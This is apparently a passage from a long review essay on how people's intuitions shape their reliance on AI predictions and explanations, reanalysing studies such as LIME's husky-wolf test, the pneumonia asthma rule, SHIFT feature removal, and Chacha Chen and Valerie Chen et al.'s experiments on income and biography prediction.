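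They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the other two mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. Ten students said they would trust the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned the snow or background as something it might be using. After seeing LIME explanations of the same ten predictions, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

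Students who could tell the animals apart didn't need the explanations to find the two errors. The students learned the model's rule from the explanations, which is the gain that Theorem 1 allows. Because they knew that snow isn't part of a wolf, they could then predict errors on photographs they hadn't seen. The evidence is limited because the classifier was unusually bad, the students had learned about misleading correlations in class, and no comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations.

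Another experiment in the same paper checked such judgements against new data. Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare the original religion classifier with one trained on text with many of the misleading words removed. The original was more accurate on held-out posts from the same source (94.0% against 88.6%) but much less accurate on web pages about religion from elsewhere (57.3% against 69.0%). The participants knew only the basics of religion and did not know these scores, but most of them used the explanations to pick the classifier that did better on the web pages.

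In a third experiment, crowdworkers improved the original classifier by deleting words they considered irrelevant. They worked in three rounds, each taking less than four minutes on average, and the resulting classifiers did better on the new web pages. People largely agreed about what to remove. Of the roughly 200 words deleted, 174 were chosen by at least half of the participants. In these experiments, conflicts between people's beliefs and the model's reasons tracked error only on new pages. Someone who tested the classifiers on more of the original posts would have concluded that the "irrelevant" words were useful.

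*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts a famous medical case of the same problem. In the mid-1990s, researchers built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One of the models consisted of readable rules, and one rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

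A model that had learned this pattern might have advised sending these patients home. The most accurate models were neural networks, and the researchers assumed that these had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have fixed that fault, but they decided against using the networks on patients because they couldn't tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression instead, a simpler method whose weights people can read and change.

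Caruana and colleagues later returned to data from the project, on 14,199 patients with 46 features each. They used a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect every part. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.) The model showed the asthma pattern again. It also lowered the predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier or more intensive care. An expert can delete such a curve or redraw it by hand.

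By the definitions used so far, the asthma rule was not an error. The labels recorded who died after the care they actually received, and the model was right about that f. The hospital wanted to know who would be in danger without that care, which is a different f that no label recorded. The doctors' belief would have looked wrong, and the model right, in a test on held-out patients from the same hospitals. So whether a conflict is correlated with error can depend on which outcome the labels record, and people sometimes know it's the wrong outcome when the data can't show that.

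Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues later had doctors check the parts of another model of this type, one that predicts which patients will soon return to intensive care (*Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*, 2022). The doctors removed the parts they found problematic.

Experts' corrections can reduce measured accuracy. In *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) modelled where the ground slid sideways in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. Shallow groundwater normally makes sliding more likely, because more of the soil is wet enough to lose its strength. The model had learned the opposite for water less than 0.7 metres down. Only 21 sites in the training data had water that shallow, and the ground had slid at two of them. Hsiao and colleagues suspect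 that something the model had no data on, such as soil type, protected the other 19.

They redrew this curve and others to agree with the physics, and accuracy fell by 4–5%. For the shallow sites in Christchurch, the model's rule fits the records better than the experts' belief. The experts expect their belief to fit better than the model's rule at sites with different soil. This is reasonable, but data from one earthquake can't show whether they are right.

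### Removing irrelevant features from a language model

Doctors can inspect a curve for asthma because asthma is one of the model's inputs, but a language model has no such list of named features. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to find internal features that people could recognise, then removed the ones that were irrelevant to the task, a method called Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT).

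The task was to tell from a short biography whether someone was a professor or a nurse. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. A classifier could therefore get every training case right by using gender alone, and nothing in the labels showed that this rule was wrong. The test data had equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and identified the 67 features that contributed most to the classifier's accuracy. For each feature, they looked at the texts that activated it most strongly and the words it made more or less likely. They judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, including features that promote female-associated words in biographies of women, and set all 55 to zero.

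| Classifier | Profession correct | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed with the help of test-type labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The middle column shows how often the answer matched the person's gender, with "nurse" counting as a match for women. A classifier that ignores gender would score about 50%. The last column gives the classifier's lowest accuracy on profession among the four groups, one of which is male nurses.

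Selecting features by human judgement worked as well for predicting profession as selecting them using labels that separate gender from profession, and it worked better for the worst group. This closely fits Chacha Chen et al.'s argument. The training data could not be used to distinguish a rule based on gender from one based on profession, but the researchers could tell them apart because they knew that nurses need not be women. They also had to recognise what the features represented. When Marks and colleagues tried the same procedure on individual neurons, they could interpret almost none of them and gave up.

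But the judges were the researchers, who had planted the misleading signal and knew that it was gender. SHIFT is meant to work even if nobody knows the signal in advance. A harder test would give the 67 features to people who didn't know what was wrong with the classifier.

Much of the later work has automated the human step. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turned SHIFT into a score for the quality of autoencoders:

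(accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

By this formula, human judgement in the original experiment recovered (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 86% of the possible improvement. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used an automated version that trains a probe to predict the misleading signal and removes the features that matter most to the probe. This requires someone to name the signal beforehand and provide labels for it. A person who inspects features one by one could, in principle, notice a problem nobody had thought of.

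Better features may also help. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that accuracy on profession was 90.2% with autoencoders specialised for a subject area and 88.5% with a general one, while accuracy for the worst group was 88.5% and 76.0% respectively. However, the features for the specialised version were selected with labelled data, while the figures for the general one are identical to those that Marks and colleagues obtained with human judgement. The improvement could come from the autoencoder, the selection method or both.

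Some of the newest methods still involve people. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), researchers repeated the biography test and again picked out the gender-related features by hand. Their method needed fewer features than SHIFT and much less computing time, especially for large models. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a way to find an unwanted trait without labels and keep further training from making a model more reliant on it. But it defines the unwanted trait by contrast with the task signal that "we wish fine-tuning to improve", so people still decide what the model is supposed to learn.

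## An experiment that removes intuition: predicting income from education and age

To test how much people's beliefs matter, Chacha Chen et al. gave two groups the same task but tried to prevent one group from using their beliefs. Participants judged from someone's education and age whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers recruited 242 participants on the crowdsourcing site Prolific. Of these, 136 saw the two features under their real names (the regular group), and 106 saw them as "feature A" and "feature B", with numbers for values (the anonymised group). For example, a 25-year-old with a master's degree became 0.85 on feature A and 0.13 on feature B. Everyone also saw an AI's prediction and an explanation showing which feature the AI had used.

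The researchers invented the predictions and explanations of a fictional AI. This set-up, known as Wizard of Oz, let them decide exactly when the AI's reasons would conflict with people's beliefs.

### Eight kinds of item

The researchers expected most people to hold a relevance intuition, that education matters more than age, and a mechanism intuition, that income rises with both. An explanation fits the relevance intuition if it highlights education. It fits the mechanism intuition if the highlighted feature and the predicted income are both high or both low, for instance if it highlights age and the model predicts a high income for an older person.

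| Item | Education | Age | Predicted income | Highlighted feature | Fits relevance | Fits mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Master's | 23–26 | Above $50,000 | Education | Yes | Yes |
| B | Middle school | 46–49 | Below $50,000 | Education | Yes | Yes |
| C | Master's | 23–26 | Below $50,000 | Age | No | Yes |
| D | Middle school | 46–49 | Above $50,000 | Age | No | Yes |
| E | Master's | 23–26 | Below $50,000 | Education | Yes | No |
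| F | Middle school | 46–49 | Above $50,000 | Education | Yes | No |
| G | Master's | 23–26 | Above $50,000 | Age | No | No |
| H | Middle school | 46–49 | Below $50,000 | Age | No | No |

Every profile is high on one feature and low on the other, because it makes no difference which feature matters more when both are high or both are low. Two profiles, two predictions and two possible highlights give eight combinations, and each participant judged one item of each type in random order. The exact ages varied to make the task seem less artificial. The researchers made two versions of every item and chose ages that averaged 36 within each group of items, A to D and E to H.

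For each profile, the AI predicts a high income twice and a low income twice. Someone who ignores the AI and always gives the same answer for the same profile will therefore agree with it on exactly four of the eight items, whatever they believe about income. Someone who guesses at random will also agree with it half the time on average. Agreement above 50% is a sign that the AI influenced people's answers.

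Before starting, the regular group answered questions about how education and age relate to income and which of the two is the better indicator. Only 70 of the 136 gave all the answers the researchers expected, although the researchers had picked a task on which people's beliefs seemed easy to guess.

### Four hypotheses and their results

Chacha Chen et al. measured how often participants gave the same answer as the AI, and treated disagreement as a sign that a participant thought the AI was wrong. They tested the first of their four hypotheses by comparing the two groups on all eight items, and the other three using only the 70 people in the regular group who held the assumed intuitions.

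| Hypothesis | Agreement compared | Result | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1: people agree more when they lack intuitions | Anonymised group against regular group | 70.64% against 54.32% | t = 7.29, p < 0.001 |
| H2a: people agree more when the explanation fits their relevance intuition | AB against CD | 90.71% against 25.00% | t = 14.25, p < 0.001 |
| H2b: people agree more when it fits their mechanism intuition | AB against EF | 90.71% against 22.14% | t = 15.01, p < 0.001 |
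| H2c: people agree more when it fits both intuitions than when it fits neither | AB against GH | 90.71% against 83.57% | t = 2.44, p = 0.017 |

The results supported all four. The largest differences, however, say the least about explanations.

### Why AB against GH is the informative comparison

Chacha Chen et al. describe a participant called Alice, who holds both of the assumed intuitions. Shown a young person with a master's degree, Alice would guess a high income without any help. The AI predicts a high income in item A and a low one in item C. If Alice never looks at the explanations, she will answer "high" both times, which counts as agreeing with the AI on A and disagreeing on C. Many participants like her would produce the pattern that H2a predicts. They would also produce the pattern that H2b predicts for A and E, for the same reason. Chacha Chen et al. acknowledge this and say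 that neither result can establish an effect of the explanation.

Items A and G have the same profile and prediction and differ only in the highlighted feature. The same is true of B and H. If Alice ignored the explanations, she would agree with the predictions equally often for AB and GH, so any difference in her agreement has to come from the explanations.

Each of the 70 people judged two items from each pair, giving 140 answers per pair. They agreed with the AI 127 times on AB and 117 times on GH, a difference of 7 percentage points. The reported t value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 13 points, so the effect could be very small.

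Whether these people agreed depended far more on the prediction itself than on the reason shown on the screen, which changed few of their answers. They agreed 244 times out of 280 (87%) on the four items where the prediction matched what they would have guessed (A, B, G and H), and 66 times out of 280 (24%) on the four where it contradicted their guess.

CD and EF also share profiles and predictions and differ only in the highlight, although none of the four hypotheses compares them. People agreed with the AI 35 times on CD, where the explanation conflicted only with the relevance intuition, and 31 times on EF, where it conflicted only with the mechanism intuition. A difference of four answers is too small to show which kind of conflict matters more. Comparing AB with GH can't show this either, because the explanations in GH conflict with both intuitions. This is unavoidable on a mixed profile,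 because moving the highlight to the other feature while keeping the same prediction always changes whether the explanation fits each intuition.

### The doubts led people away from their own view

In items G and H, the AI makes the same prediction Alice would have made, but its reason should bother her. In item G, the AI predicts a high income for a young graduate and gives the person's low age as the reason. If this makes Alice reject the prediction, she has to answer "low", which goes against her own belief about education. The extra disagreement on GH therefore comes from people giving up an answer their intuitions supported because the AI had reached it for a bad reason.

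If education is the better predictor of income, those ten answers were mistakes. Participants had only two labels to choose from and could not ask for a second opinion, so they could express doubt about a prediction only by giving the opposite answer.

Chacha Chen et al. also argue that H2c can hold only if the explanation made people suspect an error and this suspicion then changed their answer, which is the arrow from Z^H to Y^H. But highlighting age may have reminded some participants that the graduate was 24, and that people of 24 seldom earn much. They would then have changed their minds about the graduate's income first and concluded afterwards that the AI was wrong. Comparing AB with GH shows that the explanation had an effect, but the order in which the beliefs changed remains as hard to establish as it was for Ana and Ben.

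### How the choice of items affects H1

H1 is the hypothesis that best matches the title of the experiment's theory, since it compares people who have intuitions with people who supposedly lack them. The regular group agreed with the AI on 591 of 1,088 answers (54.32%), barely above the 50% they would have reached by ignoring it. The 66 people in that group who did not hold the assumed intuitions agreed on 281 of 528 answers (53%). They agreed about as often as the other 70 because half of the predictions would contradict anyone with a settled view, including someone who thinks age matters more than education.

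A different mix of predictions would have given a different result. Suppose people with the assumed intuitions continued to accept 87% of the predictions that match their guess and 24% of those that don't. If a share m of the predictions matched, their overall agreement would be about

0.87m + 0.24(1 − m).

At m = 0.5, as in the experiment, this is 55%. At m = 0.8 it is 74%, which is higher than the anonymised group's 70.64%. The two would be equal at m ≈ 0.74. So if a model's predictions usually seemed sensible, people with intuitions might agree with it more often than people without them. This calculation is rough, because people would probably also trust such a model more and start to accept some of its odd predictions. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Valerie Chen et al., 2023) takes up the separate question of how often a real model's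 income predictions conflict with people's intuitions.

The groups differed in more than the names of the features. The anonymised group read that the AI uses education, age and "many other factors", and that a neural network combines them into features A and B. To these participants, the AI would have seemed to have much more information about each person than they did, which is a sensible reason to defer to it. The regular group had just answered questions about what determines income, which may have encouraged them to rely on their own opinions. Either of these could account for some of the 16-point difference.

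### What the anonymised group still believed

A table in an appendix to the paper gives the average agreement for each type of item, but the column for the anonymised group can't be right as labelled. All its entries are below 50%, yet the group's average over the same items is 70.64%. The entries make sense as standard deviations, which someone seems to have copied into the column by mistake.

The mistake is reversible. Each participant judged one item of each type and either agreed (1) or didn't (0). If a share p of them agreed, the standard deviation of these ones and zeros is √(p(1 − p)). For item A, suppose that 84 of the 106 agreed:

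p = 84/106 = 0.792, and √(0.792 × 0.208) ≈ 0.41,

which is the entry for A. Each possible number of people gives a slightly different value, so one can work back from the standard deviation to the count. The only ambiguity is that 22 agreements would give the same value as 84, because swapping the ones and zeros doesn't change how spread out they are. The reported average settles this. Taking the larger count for every item gives 599 agreements out of 848, which is 70.64%, and taking the smaller count for any item would make the total too low.

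| Item | Highlighted feature | Prediction goes the same way as the highlighted value | Agreements out of 106 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Feature A | Yes | 84 |
| B | Feature A | Yes | 76 |
| C | Feature B | Yes | 83 |
| D | Feature B | Yes | 86 |
| E | Feature A | No | 71 |
| F | Feature A | No | 66 |
| G | Feature B | No | 67 |
| H | Feature B | No | 66 |

On these items, the anonymised participants agreed more often when a high value went with a high prediction, or a low value with a low one (329 times out of 424, or 77.6%), than when the two went in opposite directions (270 times, or 63.7%). This gap is about four and a half standard errors if we treat the answers as independent, which is only roughly true because each person gave eight. The difference is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

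Renaming the features removed the relevance intuition. Participants could not tell which feature was which, and they agreed about equally often when the explanation pointed to feature A, which was education (297 times), and when it pointed to feature B, which was age (302 times). But they still seem to have assumed that higher numbers mean higher income, a mechanism intuition that renaming did not remove. Chacha Chen et al. expected something like this, since they write that participants who saw the anonymised features should have limited intuitions, "especially on relevance".

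The assumption that "more of this means more of that" may be a general habit of reading numbers rather than a belief about income, in which case the anonymised group may have had no task-specific intuition. But these participants knew that they were predicting income and that features A and B came from things like education and age, most of which people would expect to go with higher pay, so the habit and the belief are hard to separate. Values without an order, such as colours, would have avoided the problem. The unlabelled curves that Baer and colleagues used are closer to a task people know nothing about.

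These participants rejected almost three predictions in ten, and they rejected more when the explanation looked odd. "Blindly follow" therefore does not describe them well, although Chacha Chen et al. framed H1 as a test of whether people without intuitions do this with the AI. The instructions may have prompted the rejections by telling participants that the AI was not perfect and that the explanation would hopefully help them spot its mistakes. A mismatch between the number and the prediction was almost the only thing in the display that could look like a mistake.

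This mismatch affected the anonymised group more than the corresponding one affected the 70 people with intuitions. Agreement differed between AB and GH by 13 points in the anonymised group (160 against 133 out of 212) and by 7 points in the group with intuitions. The confidence interval around the 7 points is wide enough that the two effects could be the same size. Still, nothing suggests that people needed the features' real names to react to an explanation that seemed not to fit.

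### Agreement without correct answers

The profiles did not describe real people, so no item had a correct answer. The experiment therefore measured agreement with the AI and could not measure whether anyone detected its errors.

One can see how much this matters by inventing the missing labels, assuming first that income depends only on education and then that it depends only on age.

| If income depended only on | AI correct | The 70 people with the assumed intuitions correct | Anonymised group correct |
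|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 50% | 82% | 48% |
| Age | 50% | 18% | 52% |

The answers are the same in both rows. In the first, the 70 people were good at overruling a poor AI, and in the second they rejected most of its correct predictions. The anonymised group did about as well as the AI in both rows, as expected, because they couldn't tell which feature was education and which was age.

The first row is closer to reality. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median weekly earnings of full-time wage and salary workers*, median earnings in 2025 were $1,876 a week for workers with a master's degree and $770 for those without a high-school diploma. That is about $98,000 and $40,000 a year, on either side of the $50,000 line. But those figures cover full-time workers aged 25 and over, and the experiment's graduates were 23 to 26. The figures make the education intuition reasonable,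 but they don't give the correct answer for an imaginary 24-year-old.

Chacha Chen et al. nevertheless conclude from H1 that people without strong intuitions over-rely on AI predictions. But nobody can say which of these predictions were wrong. The conclusion also fits badly with the proof of Theorem 2, which implies that if the anonymised participants had no intuitions, and had reason to think the AI was better than a coin toss, they should have agreed with it every time. By that standard, participants who agreed with it 71% of the time relied on it too little.

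Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, set out what a researcher would need in order to settle the matter. They define a person's reliance level as

P(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer),

that is, how often she goes with the AI when the two of them disagree. They then work out the same quantity for an ideal reasoner who sees the case and both answers and picks whichever is more likely to be right. Someone over-relies on the AI if her level is higher than the ideal reasoner's, and under-relies if it is lower. The definition needs the person's own answer from before she saw the prediction, and it needs correct labels to work out the ideal level.

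This experiment collected neither. One can guess the own answers of the 70 people with the assumed intuitions from their beliefs, which gives a reliance level of about 24%. The ideal level is unknown. It would be 0% if income depended only on education and 100% if it depended only on age.

The problem is common. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can blame participants for poor decisions only if the participants had enough information to work out, in principle, the best decision. They examined 39 experiments on AI-assisted decisions that drew conclusions about flaws in how people decide, and only 10 met this standard in at least one condition. Hullman and colleagues add that an experiment that relies on what participants already know also tests whether their beliefs happen to match the data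 behind the task. The income experiment had no such data for participants' beliefs to match.

None of this undermines the finding that people judge an AI's predictions partly by comparing them with what they believe, but Chacha Chen et al. say that the study does not directly validate the theorems. Theorem 1 concerns people who can't see the prediction, but every participant saw it. Theorem 2 compares showing people a prediction and an explanation with showing them only the prediction, but every participant got an explanation. A direct test of Theorem 2 would need some participants who see only the predictions, features that don't suggest a higher or lower income, and real cases, so that the researchers could count how many of the model's errors each group caught.

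## How people use intuition when a real model is wrong

Valerie Chen et al. tested people on real cases with predictions from real models. They also asked participants to think aloud, because scores alone don't show why someone accepts one prediction and overrules another.

Each of the 26 participants did one of two tasks. In the income task, they used nine attributes, such as age, occupation and weekly work hours, to judge whether someone in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. In the biography task, they read an online biography and guessed whether its subject was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. The model for each task was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. On held-out data, the income model was correct 80.8% of the time and the biography model 75.4%.

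After five practice cases with feedback, participants judged 16 cases without help and without learning the answers. They then judged the same 16 in a different order while seeing the model's prediction for each. For eight cases, they also saw a feature-based explanation from LIME, shown as bars for income and highlighted words for biographies. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar cases from the training data, each with the model's prediction and the true label. The researchers picked the cases so that the model got six of the 16 wrong, three with each kind of explanation.

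| Task | People alone | With features | With examples | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% | 62.5% |
| Biographies | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% | 62.5% |

With examples, people scored higher on both tasks than either they or the model did alone, which is called complementary performance. Feature displays did not significantly improve people's scores compared with working without help.

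### Which errors people caught

Everyone answered once before getting help and again afterward. Across the two tasks, people made 208 decisions with each kind of explanation. In both sets, 126 of the first answers were right, compared with 130 of the final answers with feature-based explanations and 148 with example-based ones.

| Model's prediction | First answer | Final answer right, with features | Final answer right, with examples |
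|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 13 of 31 (42%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 of 47 (6%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Right | Right | 89 of 95 (94%) | 88 of 88 (100%) |
| Right | Wrong | 25 of 35 (71%) | 26 of 42 (62%) |

When the model was right, people gave the correct final answer 114 times out of 130 with either kind of explanation. Results differed between the two only when the model was wrong: people were right 34 times out of 78 with examples and 16 times with features.

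Neither kind of explanation helped people catch more of the model's errors than they had caught on their own. On the wrong predictions explained with examples, people were right 38 times without help and 34 times with it. On those explained with features, the count fell from 31 to 16. Examples helped mostly because people accepted more of the model's correct predictions and were only slightly worse at resisting its wrong ones.

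When the model was wrong on biographies, people kept 75% of their correct first answers with examples and 41% with features. On income, they kept 50% and 43%, a difference of about one decision in this small sample.

### Three routes to overruling a prediction

From what participants said, Valerie Chen et al. identified three ways in which they came to overrule the model.

One way people come to overrule a model is through a strong intuition about the outcome. A participant who knew something about trucking believed that drivers who haul private goods earn well, and said, "I'm actually going to ignore the AI prediction." People don't need an explanation of the model's prediction to do this. Ben also relied on his intuition when he overruled the model on young graduates.

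People also use their intuition about features to judge the explanation. Chacha Chen et al. describe this use of intuition in terms of relevance and mechanism. One participant saw that the model had picked up the word "university" in a biography but had missed "adjunct" in "adjunct clinical lecturer", and concluded, "That indicates professor is not the actual profession." When shown examples as explanations, people used similar beliefs to decide whether a past case was comparable. One thought that the difference between an associate's and a bachelor's degree could matter at a certain age.

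People's beliefs about features were more varied than the two kinds in the theory. Some concerned how features combine, such as whether self-employment matters much for someone in a trade. Others concerned things the table didn't list, such as career stage, which one participant inferred from a person's age, education and job. That participant might then object that the model gave age too little weight.

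The remaining route is intuition about the model's limits. When the model had been wrong about both similar cases, participants took this as a sign that it might be wrong again. One described its predictions for those cases as "completely off from the actual income". Some participants, mostly those with machine learning experience, also distrusted predictions that gave a lot of weight to gender, or thought the model would do badly on oddly formatted biographies. Someone using this kind of intuition may suspect an error before forming any view of the right answer, as Ana did.

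These routes are themes in what people said, and the researchers warn that their data can't isolate the effect of any one of them. A participant might lean towards "professor", notice that the model got both similar biographies wrong, and only then feel sure enough to overrule it. Each route can also lead people to reject a correct prediction.

### How people gave up correct answers

With feature displays, people abandoned a correct first answer for the model's wrong prediction more often than they kept it. They switched this way in eight decisions about income. In five of these, they said they weren't sure and deferred to the model. In the other three, they agreed with the explanation but had looked at only some of the features. They also switched in ten decisions about biographies. They were unsure in three, agreed with the explanation in three, and followed the model in four despite disagreeing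 with the explanation, for example because the highlighted words seemed meaningless.

Valerie Chen et al. conclude that feature displays disrupt people's own judgement. The highlights appeared on the biography itself, so participants saw the model's reasons while they were still reading. One complained that this made them "think less", and another described the approach as "scan the pink, scan the blue". The examples appeared separately from the biography, so people could form an opinion first and ignore the examples if they felt confident.

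We can't tell from the experiment how much of the damage the explanations caused, because no one saw the model's predictions without them. An unsure person might defer just as often to a prediction without an explanation. Comparing example-based with feature-based explanations avoids this problem, since people saw the prediction with both. They kept 63% of their correct first answers with examples and 42% with features, but this was only 69 decisions, so the gap could be due to chance. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports a related effect in a simplified hiring task, where people who saw the AI's reasoning trusted the AI more but made less use of what only they knew.

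Feature displays also led people to reject correct predictions. In six of the 95 decisions where both the first answer and the model were right, participants switched to a wrong answer, mainly because they disagreed with something in the explanation, which could be as trivial as the exact weight of a feature. One participant objected that "the weight for occupation is not high enough". The same thing seemed to happen in the experiment with invented predictions, but the switches here were definitely mistakes because the cases had true labels. When participants saw examples instead, they made no such switches in 88 decisions.

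Intuition is hard to use partly because people seldom know exactly how much weight each feature should have. Someone can be confident that occupation matters more than place of birth without knowing how much each should contribute to a prediction. When a chart shows precise contributions, she ends up judging exact amounts, about which her intuition is weak, and a small mismatch then looks like evidence of an error.

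The feature displays contained a useful warning, but people hardly noticed it. Valerie Chen et al. marked the displays in which the weights for and against the prediction came closest to cancelling out. By their counts, the model was wrong in 41 of these 64 decisions (64%), compared with 37 of the other 144 (26%). People caught 22% of the errors that came with this warning and 19% of those that came without it. The researchers report that when the model was wrong and people had first been right, participants commented on such a balance only twice. Nobody had told them how often balanced weights went with errors, and such weights are much harder to recognise as a warning than a wrong prediction about a similar case.

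### Did the examples help, or the true labels?

The experiment compares two forms of explanation, LIME's weights and examples. Unlike the weights, the examples also showed what was true of two other people. This is extra information about the task, so Theorem 2 does not cover the examples.

Valerie Chen et al. point out that someone who copied the true label of the nearest case would score only 63% on income and 60% on biographies. They infer that people had to reason about the examples to do better. But people could also have done much better than copying by following a simple rule based on the labels.

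In all 23 decisions where the model had been wrong about both similar cases, it was also wrong about the case in question. People correctly overruled it in 20 of them. In the other 55 decisions where the model was wrong, people were right only 14 times (25%), not much better than the 21% with feature displays.

Suppose a participant had chosen the opposite of the model's answer whenever it was wrong about both similar people, and followed the model otherwise. On income, they would have been correct 78 times out of 104 (75%), compared with the 71.1% that people actually achieved. This rule requires no opinion about what income depends on. However, it was chosen with hindsight, and the model being wrong about both similar people would probably not be a perfect warning in a larger sample. The errors the rule exposes may also have been easier to spot, since people had been right without help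 in 15 of the 23 decisions.

This warning can also explain why the results of other experiments disagree. Valerie Chen et al. note that Wang and Yin, who found no benefit from examples, showed participants only past cases that the model got right. Participants can't learn from such examples that the model does badly on similar people.

### How much depends on this experiment's design

The complementary performance in this experiment depends on the unusually high share of errors. The researchers included so many in order to study overreliance, but this also brought the model's accuracy down to about the level of the participants. One can estimate what would have happened at its normal accuracy by assuming that people would respond to right and wrong predictions as they did in the experiment. On income, with examples, they answered correctly in 59 of 65 decisions when the model was right and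 15 of 39 when it was wrong:

0.808 × 59/65 + 0.192 × 15/39 ≈ 0.807

The result is 80.7%, almost the same as the model's 80.8%. The same calculation for biographies gives 75.8%, compared with 75.4% for the model. So with a normal share of errors, people given examples would only have matched the model.

Feature displays look better in this calculation. People would have scored about 73% with them on both tasks, compared with 67% on income and 63% on biographies without help. That would still be worse than copying the model. In practice, people might trust a model more if it made fewer mistakes, and then catch a smaller share of its errors.

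The sample is another limitation. Valerie Chen et al. advertised on Twitter and on message boards inside a large technology company, and chose 26 of the 237 people who signed up. They tried to include people with different backgrounds, but 73% of the participants had a graduate degree, 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning, and only one had no experience with it. Participants with this much expertise may be unusually good at recognising when a model is unreliable.

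The statistical evidence is also weak, because each task had only 13 people. The gain from examples over working alone was significant on biographies (p = 0.04) but only marginally significant on income (p = 0.07). The researchers call this analysis exploratory and advise readers to focus on the trends.

People answered each case alone first, then again with help, and they thought aloud only the second time. Some of the gain over working alone could therefore come from looking again more carefully. In a pilot, participants often failed to recognise the repeated cases, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. Giving a first answer may also have made people more attached to their own view. Neither problem can easily explain the difference between examples and features, because people saw both on their second attempt, in random order.

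The researchers suggest that examples are especially useful to people who know little about a task, since they can take a visible mistake on a similar case as a warning without needing much knowledge. As evidence, they report that the five participants with the lowest scores improved from 43.8% alone to 52.5% with examples. This evidence is weak, because people selected for a low score will usually do better next time by chance.

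Participants' preferences often did not match what helped them. Eleven preferred features, often because they found them easier to take in, and ten preferred examples. Seven of the eleven who preferred features had done better with examples.

### Larger studies

Later experiments with many more people have not found the same advantage for examples. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) tested whether this advantage would remain when people didn't have to think aloud. With 274 people, they compared explanations that used features, examples or both with advice that had no explanation. None of the explanations improved people's reliance on the AI. People relied more on wrong advice when the display included examples, although these displays seemed to make the predictions easier to understand.

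One possible reason is that people who aren't thinking aloud pay less attention. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants in an online experiment often spent very little time on the explanations, and some clearly didn't look at them in detail. But the persuasive explanations in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* made people take longer to decide without making them more accurate.

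A study of loan applications is more informative about the role of the true labels. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested 288 people on eight applications, three of which the AI got wrong. They modelled their examples on those of Valerie Chen et al., but showed only the AI's predictions for the similar applicants, not the correct decisions. These examples had no measurable effect. Feature-based explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy either (p = 0.035, against a threshold of 0.01 corrected for multiple tests).

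Across all the groups with AI advice, only 28%, 27% and 15% of answers were right on the three applications that the AI got wrong. We would expect the result for examples if the true labels had produced most of their benefit in the earlier experiment. However, Cau and Spano also used a different task, displayed the AI's confidence and ran their study as an online survey, so the missing labels may not be the only reason the results differ.

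The choice of examples also affects how well people notice errors. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) compares the nearest cases with cases selected for being typical of their class. The typical cases helped non-experts identify wrong predictions and decide faster, in about 13 seconds instead of 16.

Better evidence supports the idea that visible signs of unreliability help people. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with a language model's answers, some of which included supporting details. These details made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. But when the details contradicted each other, people relied on wrong answers less than when they saw no details.

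People may have used the contradiction as a warning about the model, much as others had used its mistakes on similar cases. The evidence is limited, because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. These contradictions arose naturally, so the answers may also have differed in other ways. The supporting details were arguments for an answer, not necessarily descriptions of how the model reached it.

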